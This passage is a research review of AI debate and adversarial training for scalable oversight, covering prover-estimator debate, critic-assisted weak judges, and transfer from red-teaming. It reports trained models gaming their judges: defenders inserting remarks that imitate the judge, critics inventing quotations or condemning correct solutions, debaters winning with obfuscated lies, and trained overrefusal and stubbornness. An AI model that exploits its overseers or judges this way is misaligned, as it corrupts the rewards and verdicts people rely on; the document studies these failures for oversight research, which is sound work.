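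The fourth premise looks weaker for the aims in question. Irving and colleagues worry that people may believe whatever they want to hear, and a judge who enjoys praise may side with a flatterer even after the opponent points out the flattery. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives choosing a restaurant and choosing an immigration policy as examples where a compelling lie may beat the right answer. Debaters are rewarded for persuading the judge, and Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that the persuasive answer is not always the true one.

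Training may not produce lasting honesty either. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models become honest and, without practice, lose the ability to refute lies, so a model that goes back to lying starts to win.

### A flaw that neither side can find

The second premise fails when a false argument is too long to search. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), after running debates between people. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues illustrate it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) with a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and supports this by dividing all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and saying that none contains a factor. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so they know that at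 least one of the ten claims is false. But they would have to find a factor to learn which one, and neither can do that.

If one of the ten claims is false, the opponent has one chance in ten of picking it. If the liar divides each range twice more, the chance falls to one in a thousand. The liar will then nearly always win if the judge expects the opponent to locate the flaw. Accepting "there must be a mistake somewhere" instead would let the opponent defeat any long argument, including a correct one. Much of what people ask for poses the same problem, since a long program or a business plan may well contain a mistake that neither the writer nor the reviewer can find.

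The solution that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose is to let the opponent express doubt without locating the flaw. One debater, the prover, makes a case, and the other, the estimator, gives probabilities:

1. The prover states a claim and breaks it into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how their truth is connected.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
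4. The debate continues on that subclaim, which the prover breaks up in turn.
5. At the end, a person judges a claim small enough to check.

The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. It gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it is right, and loses if it is wrong. Nobody checks whether claims are true before the last round, so an error in an earlier round means that the probabilities for the subclaims are inconsistent with the probability for the main claim.

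In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can treat exactly one subclaim as false, with each equally likely to be the false one. It then gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 90%, which is consistent. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and challenges the 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average, the prover gains nothing by lying, even though nobody ever finds the factor.

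The proof that honesty pays needs several assumptions. The honest prover must know the right answer to every subclaim. The estimator must also have roughly the prover's abilities, which is reasonable if both are the same model. The most restrictive assumption is stability. If each subclaim has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then the conclusion must satisfy

$$\Pr[\text{conclusion changes}]\le\rho\,\varepsilon$$

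for some fairly small number $\rho$. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. At least a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, and this gives $\rho=4$. For a proof with ten essential steps, $\rho=10$. If each step is wrong 10% of the time and no two are ever wrong together, some step is always wrong and the proof always fails.

With $d$ rounds of splitting, an honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of $1/\rho^{d+1}$. For three rounds, that is 1/256 when $\rho=4$ and 1/10,000 when $\rho=10$, compared with a possible reward of 1 in the final round. An advantage that small could easily be lost in the noise of real training. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains the factor $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the guarantee is practical only for a handful at a time.

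If this assumption fails, some true arguments will lose, which makes debate less useful. It does not make debate less safe, because a dishonest prover gains little on average even when its argument is unstable. The July 2026 version also corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes objected that the method doesn't solve the original examples because it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. Irving agreed that how often obfuscation gets in the way remains an empirical question. Charlie Steiner had a different worry, that if people tend to rate cheerful claims as probable, the prover can use this bias in the judge to win by writing cheerful subclaims. Irving called this a big issue, and flattery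 works through the same weakness.

In the first attempt to train models this way, *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou) used reinforcement learning on questions about long texts, with rewards that followed the theory. The models consistently ended up exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or saying nothing informative. This doesn't refute the theorem, which describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. So far, though, the protocol has very little support beyond the theory.

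### Mixed results up to 2024

Most early experiments with debate gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, describes the usual setup. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't seen, and they can show the judge verified quotations from it. The experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

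*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that earlier debates of one or two turns between people had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. In its own experiments, longer debates between people helped, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got good results from debates between language models about a story the judge could not read. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the story, so part of the benefit came from finding the right passage. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues then tried mathematics, programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and found weak effects or none.

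Training models to debate also gave mixed results. A 2023 attempt did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, again on questions about stories.

These results are hard to combine because the gap between judge and debaters differed across them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, points out that hiding information from the judge leaves its reasoning intact. A weaker model used as judge may be unable to follow the arguments at all, in which case its verdicts are mostly noise. The usual form of consultancy was also easy to beat because it forced the adviser to defend wrong answers it might never have given.

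### When a critic improves the verdict

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed that handicap. One model writes a solution and argues for it, and a second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and decides for itself whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. The baseline is the same setup without the critic, and the judge can see the whole problem in both. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, so programs or hidden solutions could check every verdict.

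The measure is macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. For each class, F1 combines the share of solutions the judge puts in that class that belong there with the share of solutions in that class that the judge finds. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the solution itself, in a reviewed sample of its correct verdicts.

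| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checks, no critic (%) | Judge checks, with critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

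The critic made a large difference in three pairings and no difference distinguishable from chance in the other two. The first gain depends partly on how the judge's prompt is worded, since a simpler prompt reduced it to 7.3 points. Extra computation doesn't explain the gains on code. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second model that argued for its own solution, the results were no better than with one model.

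In the three successful pairings, the judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. This helps training more than rejecting fewer right solutions would, because approving a wrong answer teaches the defender to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

Debate helps when two conditions hold. First, the critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is on its own. In the two failed pairings, critic and judge were about equally good at this. Second, the judge has to check the critic's claims. With a critic present, the judge gpt-oss-20B mostly stopped checking and summarised what each side had said. It is not enough for a critic to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, because this was true of every debater, including the ones whose criticism didn't help.

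The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it has only five pairings and both conditions fail in the same two. The follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics problems and describes the requirement as a minimum level of ability in the judge. The share of problems a judge can solve is a poor guide to that level. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles and benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and didn't, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. It is safer to measure the critic's and the judge's accuracy on a labelled sample before relying on either.

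Letting both sides rebut each other changed only 1–6% of the verdicts in the successful pairings, with no net gain. One independent criticism seems to be enough for judging finished answers.

These critics had no reward for winning. They mostly erred by approving bad solutions and seldom invented faults, but training changes this.

### Training against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model against a critic. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from another model's verdict. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both defender and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. The questions came from competition mathematics, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure results.

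The defender writes a solution, the critic writes a short criticism, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes favour the defender, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. In one of two comparison versions, the judge sees the solution without a critic. In the other, a program rewards the defender for matching the true answer.

| Reward during training | Best accuracy on new problems (%) |
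|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge with critic | 74.7 |
| True answers | 77.3 |

Kenton and colleagues describe the improvement as recovering 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers:

$$\frac{0.7474-0.7263}{0.7730-0.7263}=\frac{0.0211}{0.0467}\approx 0.45$$

The percentage is less certain than it looks, because the gain is only 2 points and the figure for true answers comes from a single run. If that figure were 75.9%, the lower end of its margin of error, the critic would have recovered about 65% of the gap.

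The results after the peak matter more, because developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked on tasks without known answers, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment. With the judge alone, accuracy fell as training continued, even though the reward kept rising. The same happened with the weaker rubric judge in medicine. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its best.

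The transcripts show that, without a critic, the judge rewarded the defender for inserting remarks that imitated the judge or a critic. These remarks appeared in about 90% of the defender's solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the defender didn't learn these tricks, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

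Kenton and colleagues also tried having the judge compare two solutions instead of using a critic. The defender exploited this judge faster than it exploited a judge that saw a single solution. Comparing answers had made AdvGame's judge more reliable, so the value of comparison seems to depend on the task.

In another test, the defender was instructed to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about the usual level with or without a critic. This is a mild test of misbehaviour, because a model can drop an instruction more easily than a learned habit.

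### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs without a length limit, the criticisms grew longer and the critic soon won on almost every question. The judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. In a post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the defender's accuracy then collapsed. One likely reason is that when the critic defeats good and bad solutions alike, they all score near zero, so the defender can't learn which are better.

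The researchers therefore limited criticisms to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for any excess. All three limits worked, though at 150 words the critic began using bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. The drawback is that a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, training with debate leads by default to exploiting the judge.

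Even with the limit, the critic did not become honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because its reward was always higher when the defender lost. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled, for example about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this, comparing the critic to a zealous lawyer who argues the case whatever its merits. They keep only the defender's first answer after training. This is reasonable as long as nobody uses the critic to advise people.

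A weaker judge made the critic's behaviour worse. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning and limited its responses to 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution and the judge often believed them. Letting the defender reply raised accuracy nearly to the level of the normal judge without a reply. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference, which fits what Elasky and colleagues found. A rebuttal seems useful mainly when the judge can't tell when the critic is making things up.

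Another experiment bears on the claim that lies are easy to refute. Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the true answers to set its reward without showing them to it. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Persuading the judge of the truth was therefore harder to learn than recognising it, perhaps because the judge too rarely changed its verdict or its verdicts were too noisy.

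### Does the critic have to learn?

A concurrent study by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) had a similar design but a less reassuring result. They trained Qwen3-30B as defender and critic on easier mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The defender's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic, but the critic learned to exploit the judge through harsh and baseless criticism. When the critic had two turns, it first said that the solution looked correct, then condemned it in the last message, when the defender could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

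The defender could keep improving because training depends only on the differences between its scores on the same problem. If the critic's tirades cut a good solution's score from 0.8 to 0.3 and a bad one's from 0.4 to 0.1, training still favours the good solution.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems in this study were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, so Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Using a weaker judge and letting the critic speak last probably contributed as well. The published results come from one random seed, so chance may also explain part of the difference between the two studies.

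It isn't clear that the critic needs training. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and criticisms with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and selecting those that did best with a weaker judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this. Selecting the most damaging criticisms made no further detectable difference on programming, or on the puzzles and formal proofs the group also tried. Replies from the defender improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on proofs.

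Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after preliminary runs in which a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. The two findings may be compatible, because Arcadia Alignment picked the best of at most 20 solutions, which is much weaker pressure than a long training run. Over a long run, a defender has time to learn what a fixed critic misses, just as the defender in Search Self-play overfitted to a fixed attacker's questions. Arcadia Alignment's main results also cover only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

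### What a test on advice or honesty would need

The recent debate experiments use mathematics, code, puzzles and formal proofs, because researchers can check which side was right. They don't measure whether training against a critic makes a model less sycophantic, more honest or better at giving advice. The nearest work concerns persuasion. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports an advantage for sincere arguments, and Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) report that AI debate helps in assessing controversial claims. The advantage for sincerity is encouraging, but it is an average, and training can reinforce the insincere arguments that do persuade the judge, much as Cundy and Gleave's models learned which lies a detector missed.

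Debate may work less well outside mathematics. A correct solution has no material fault, so a careful judge can dismiss a quibble. But a critic can nearly always find a real fault in an essay or piece of advice, and the judge then has to decide how much it matters. A defender might try to answer every possible objection in advance, which would make its advice longer and more hedged. A test of advice should therefore measure length and usefulness as well as the number of faults.

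To expose sycophancy, a critic could point out that the user offered no evidence for a claim the defender accepted. But a critic rewarded for winning will accuse the defender of caving when it changes its answer and of stubbornness when it doesn't. A fair test would therefore include users who make sound corrections as well as users who only state an opinion, with an answer key that the judge never sees.

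A critic may help more with honesty, provided it can see what the defender saw. When the hotel assistant says "Our guests love the heated pool", a critic with access to the hotel's notes can quote the line about the pool closing in December. That would catch a true but misleading statement, which MASK doesn't count as a lie. A program should confirm that the quotation is genuine, since Kenton and colleagues' critics made up quotations. Calling the reply a lie would still require estimating what the defender believed.

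Advice is the hardest case because someone has to supply the true verdict. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. This is easy to run, but the stronger judge may share the smaller model's bias toward confident prose, so relevant experts would need to grade a sample without seeing the debate. In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, Jacob Pfau proposed asking whether a certain textbook uses one theorem to prove another, a question that calls for taste but has a known answer. Only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also valid, so the judge can't find the answer by checking the logic and has to weigh which proof is more natural.

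Any of these tests would need two comparison runs, one with no critic but the same amount of computation, and one with a critic that doesn't learn. People should also check samples of the critic's accusations from the start and end of training, as they would with an attacker's flagged answers, because a critic can learn to exploit the judge even while the defender's answers are improving.

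## Whether training on found failures prevents new ones

Even a judge that is always right, with or without a critic, only establishes that an answer is bad. The case for training on such answers combines three claims:

- Finding: the attacker finds prompts on which the defender really fails.
- Repair: after training, the defender no longer fails on those prompts.
- Transfer: the defender also fails less on other prompts of the same kind, which the attacker never wrote.

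People can check whether the search found real failures by relabelling a sample of the flagged answers, and developers can check whether training fixed those failures by running the same prompts again. But a model could pass the second test by memorising good answers to a few thousand prompts. To check whether training also prevents new failures, developers need to test the model on held-out prompts from another source.

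Transfer matters most because users seldom type the attacker's prompts. Suppose a model fails on 5% of users' requests, and a fifth of those failures come from the kinds of prompt the attacker found. If training removes all of that fifth and changes nothing else, the failure rate on users' requests falls only to 4%, even if the attack success rate drops from 90% to zero. If training also spoils 2% of the previously good answers, the failure rate on users' requests rises to 5.9%.

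New prompts from the same attacker are a weak held-out test because they resemble the attacker's earlier prompts. A3's repaired model failed far more often on an outside test of sycophancy than on A3's own test. Similarly, many models that do well on IFEval do badly on the unfamiliar constraints in IFBench.

### Questions that people wrote to fool a model

Researchers studied transfer before language models wrote the attacks. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised experiment with models that answer a question by marking words in a passage. Crowdworkers wrote questions about the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Some wrote ordinary questions, while others earned a bonus of 15 cents for each question that a model got wrong. Workers were assigned to these tasks at random, so any consistent difference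 between the two sets of questions should come from the difference in instructions.

The researchers then built training sets of equal size. The table shows how often RoBERTa, a model that none of these workers had tried to fool, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT (%) | Trained on a sample of all attempts to fool BERT (%) | Trained on ordinary questions (%) |
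|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool an earlier RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP, also adversarial | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Models trained on adversarial questions did better on adversarial tests than models trained on ordinary questions, but worse on most other tests. BERT scored significantly higher on 9 of 12 outside test sets when trained on ordinary questions, by more than 10 points on six of them. Adding the adversarial questions to an existing training set, instead of using them alone, reduced the loss in performance.

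A skewed mix of questions is a likely cause. BERT was probably good at questions about dates and people, so the workers had a reason to avoid them. In one set of 1,130 questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when" and 159 with "who", compared with 148 and 220 in a matching set of ordinary questions.

On five of the six tests in the table, a sample of all the workers' attempts made better training data than only the attempts that fooled the model. Automated searches often keep only the prompts that make the defender fail, which may lose useful variety. Labelling errors could also contribute to the difference, because a question with a wrong reference answer counts as one that fooled the model, and checkers looked at only about a fifth of the questions.

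Kaushik and colleagues collected questions in a single round. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds on a different task, which was to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. They retrained the model after each round, so the workers had to keep finding new weaknesses. For the main test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 sentences without trying to fool any model.

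Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on adversarial data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It also beat a model trained on sentences written to fool a model that never changed. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. The adversarial sentences were more varied and complex than the ordinary ones, but each cost about twice as much to collect.

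However, all the sentences in training and in the main test were about the same ten paragraphs. On two outside test sets, the models from every version of the experiment did about as well as the model they started from. A long search therefore improved performance on new sentences about familiar paragraphs, but not measurably on new texts. These models are tiny by current standards, and a modern assistant might generalise better.

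### How a trained attacker narrows

The workers kept finding new tricks for 20 rounds, but an attacker trained by reinforcement learning tends to repeat what has worked. Suppose such an attacker starts out using two tricks equally often, one that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 50%. If each round of training scales each trick's share in proportion to its success rate, the better trick makes up 86% of attacks after 10 rounds and 99% after 24. The defender then gets almost no training against the other trick, which still works half the time.

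Bullwinkel and colleagues reported this narrowing in June 2026. In their method, AdvGRPO, the attacker came to rely on a few ways of framing its requests. They tried two remedies based on entropy, which measures how unpredictable the attacker's next word is. A bonus for higher entropy slightly increased the variety of attacks but was hard to tune. The other remedy, OPEFO, kept entropy stable, but the attacker's main strategy stayed the same. An attacker can phrase the same trick in many ways, so unpredictable wording doesn't guarantee a variety of tricks.

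The defender's results suggest that narrowing may have drawbacks. The table shows the share of prompts that Qwen2.5-7B answered harmfully before and after training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9 | 21.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7 | 1.7 |
| DAN | 39.3 | 24.0 |

Harmful answers fell by at least three quarters on three of the tests but by only about two fifths on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the attacker's prompts were too unlike DAN's jailbreaks, but they haven't tested this by training against a more varied attacker. AdvGame also trains against an attacker that learns, and it cut harmful answers on DAN to 10.3%, so this kind of training doesn't always leave such a gap.

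Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the narrowing with other models. Tava used a separate model to estimate how much the attacks on one harmful request differed in meaning. After 24 updates of the attacker, three runs kept 61–63% of the original spread in meaning. Over the same period, the success rate of a first attempt against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the narrowing.

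To find out why attacks become less varied, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, froze the defender in one run. After 12 updates the attacks kept 50% of their spread, compared with 89% when the defender was also learning. A defender that learns to resist the most-used trick probably makes other tricks worth trying again, but in Tava's experiments this only delayed the narrowing. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10–15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, and the reward depended only on success. This plausibly explains the narrowing, but Tava ran each version of the experiment only once.

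Rewarding variety directly has had mixed results. Padmakumar and colleagues gave their attacker extra reward for prompts unlike a set of reference attacks. In one case, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on the goals it had trained on and more often on new ones. But training collapsed with the settings that had worked best without the extra reward, and they couldn't explain why. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies instead of new wording.

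Variety can also come from the attacker's inputs. In Search Self-play, the attacker writes each question from one of 50,000 given answers, so it can't keep to a single topic, but it can still make every question hard in the same way.

### Are honesty failures more varied than jailbreaks?

Training on found failures may prevent new jailbreaks more reliably than new false statements. Jailbreaks vary widely, but a model can respond to all of them in much the same way once it recognises the harmful purpose. False beliefs have less in common. Learning that camels don't store water in their humps, for example, doesn't help a model name the capital of Australia. Habits such as checking a source or admitting doubt could transfer more widely, so how well the training generalises probably depends on whether a failure comes from missing knowledge or from a bad habit.

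The evidence from honesty research is mixed. Detectors trained on one kind of lie often missed other kinds, and training a model to resist users' objections during a conversation helped much less when users stated their opinions in the first prompt. But honesty training can also transfer broadly. After training on honest admissions about school questions, GPT-4.1 learned to reveal hidden objectives. A direct comparison would require leaving one kind of failure out of training, testing the model on it, and repeating this for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

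### Ten failures and 1,601 training methods

The closest thing to such a comparison appeared in August 2026, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported results for ten failures, including several kinds of dishonesty. The study compares many training methods and doesn't test adversarial prompt search as such. It is still relevant because it measures transfer in the same way for each failure. The search for a method works as follows:

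1. An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 reads earlier results and proposes a way to train a small open model, including the training data.
2. Another model checks the agent's code for shortcuts, such as using test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
3. The proposed method trains the small model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five tests of the failure. The agent sees the scores but never the questions.
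5. Five agents working in parallel repeat this for up to 48 hours.

If $s$ is the trained model's score on a test and $s_0$ the original model's, the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves is

$$\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that gets 80% on two tests and 0% on the third scores zero overall, while one that gets 40% on all three scores 40%. The table gives the best overall scores for the four failures related to honesty, with two security failures for comparison.

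| Failure | Small model | Improvement achieved (%) | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception under pressure | Gemma 2 2B | 82 | New incentives to deceive |
| Claims that a given source doesn't support | Llama 3.2 3B | 40 | Checking summaries |
| Concealed uncertainty | Olmo 3 7B | 39 | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5 2B | 26 | False premises over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67 | A new family of jailbreaks |
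| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5 2B | 79 | Tasks that use tools |

These scores are somewhat too high, because each is the best of many noisy results. The held-out tests are better evidence, and in them the top method beat the original model for all ten failures. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues chose held-out tests that cover the same mechanism in a new setting. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, for example, so their results don't show that fixing one would also fix the other.

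They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents a scenario, talks to the model for up to five turns and rates its worst behaviour from 1 (best) to 10. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure, but by very different amounts. In three-turn audits, the best method against prompt injection lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1, while the best method against deception lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7. A method from the middle of the deception ranking did just as well, at 5.4, so the top method's larger improvement on the original tests, which all came from MASK, brought no detectable benefit in the audits.

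Transfer also depended on using several tests in the search. When the agents optimised a single test of prompt injection, the winning method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that test. On tests they hadn't optimised, it achieved 69% for tool use, but 2% and −12% on two others. For jailbreaks, three groups of agents each optimised a different test. Each group's winning method improved results on its own test, but results barely changed on average on tests that group hadn't optimised. Chen and colleagues didn't run this experiment on any of the honesty failures.

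These results don't settle whether honesty failures are more varied than jailbreaks. Jailbreaks were varied enough that success on one test did little to predict success on others, and the small models and tests differ from one failure to the next. The sycophancy results do suggest that sycophancy itself takes varied forms. Plain fine-tuning achieved about 40% of the possible improvement on a test of biased feedback but only about 1% on ELEPHANT's accounts of personal conflicts, even though the agents were trying to improve both.

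Prompt search mainly supplies training data, and a further experiment on sycophancy suggests that better prompts may achieve little without a suitable way of training on them. When Chen and colleagues limited the agents to plain fine-tuning, the best overall score was 6% with unaltered public data and 4.5% when the agents could build any data they liked. Allowing one other technique, which trains the model to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself, raised the score to 19%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26%. The experiment used one small model, with a single run for each restriction.

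### Side effects across aims

Training a model on one kind of failure can teach it a shortcut that removes those failures but causes others. The shortcut is different for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so each needs its own check.

| Aim of training | Shortcut | Prompts that expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse disguised harmful requests | Refuse anything that looks similar | Safe requests with alarming wording |
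| Resist unsupported opinions | Never change an answer | Sound corrections from the user |
| Admit uncertainty | Hedge or abstain every time | Questions the model can answer |
| Correct false premises | Contradict whatever the prompt states | True premises in the same wording |

Refusal is the best-measured behavior. With AdvGRPO, training against a 7-billion-parameter attacker lowered the model's compliance with WildJailbreak's safe requests from 99.2% to 95.6%, and training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker lowered it to 88.8%. The model trained against the larger attacker was also safer. TruthfulQA and IFBench scores hardly changed, so the model did not become noticeably more truthful or better at following instructions.

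Refusing more can also make a model look more honest. Chen and colleagues had agents work on ten failures at once in GLM-4-32B, scored the results with the Petri audit, and rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests. Increased refusals contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. The best accepted method achieved 17% of the possible improvement on sycophancy and 23% on deception. A rejected method achieved 65% and 49%, perhaps partly because a model that declines to answer has fewer chances to flatter or deceive.

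Stubbornness can be at least as large a problem. When Llama 3.1 8B learned to resist pressure, it became much less likely to accept correct reference notes. Needless hedging is harder to compare because few studies measure it separately. One researcher who proposed a method for Chen and colleagues' study warned that a model that stops expressing beliefs would look safer but be less honest.

The usual remedy is to train on matched cases that call for opposite responses. The winning method against deception placed either a true or a false statement in otherwise identical prompts, and trained the model to continue from the true one and correct the false one. It also trained the model to follow harmless formatting instructions, so that the model wouldn't learn to ignore everything added to a question.

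Even so, the model trained with that method followed instructions less well. The best method for each of the ten failures lowered the IFEval score, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including deception and unsupported claims. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics mostly held steady. Each IFEval drop is within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance, even though several runs started from the same model. The study's check on lost ability used only 200 IFEval prompts, so a method could lose about 11 points and still pass.
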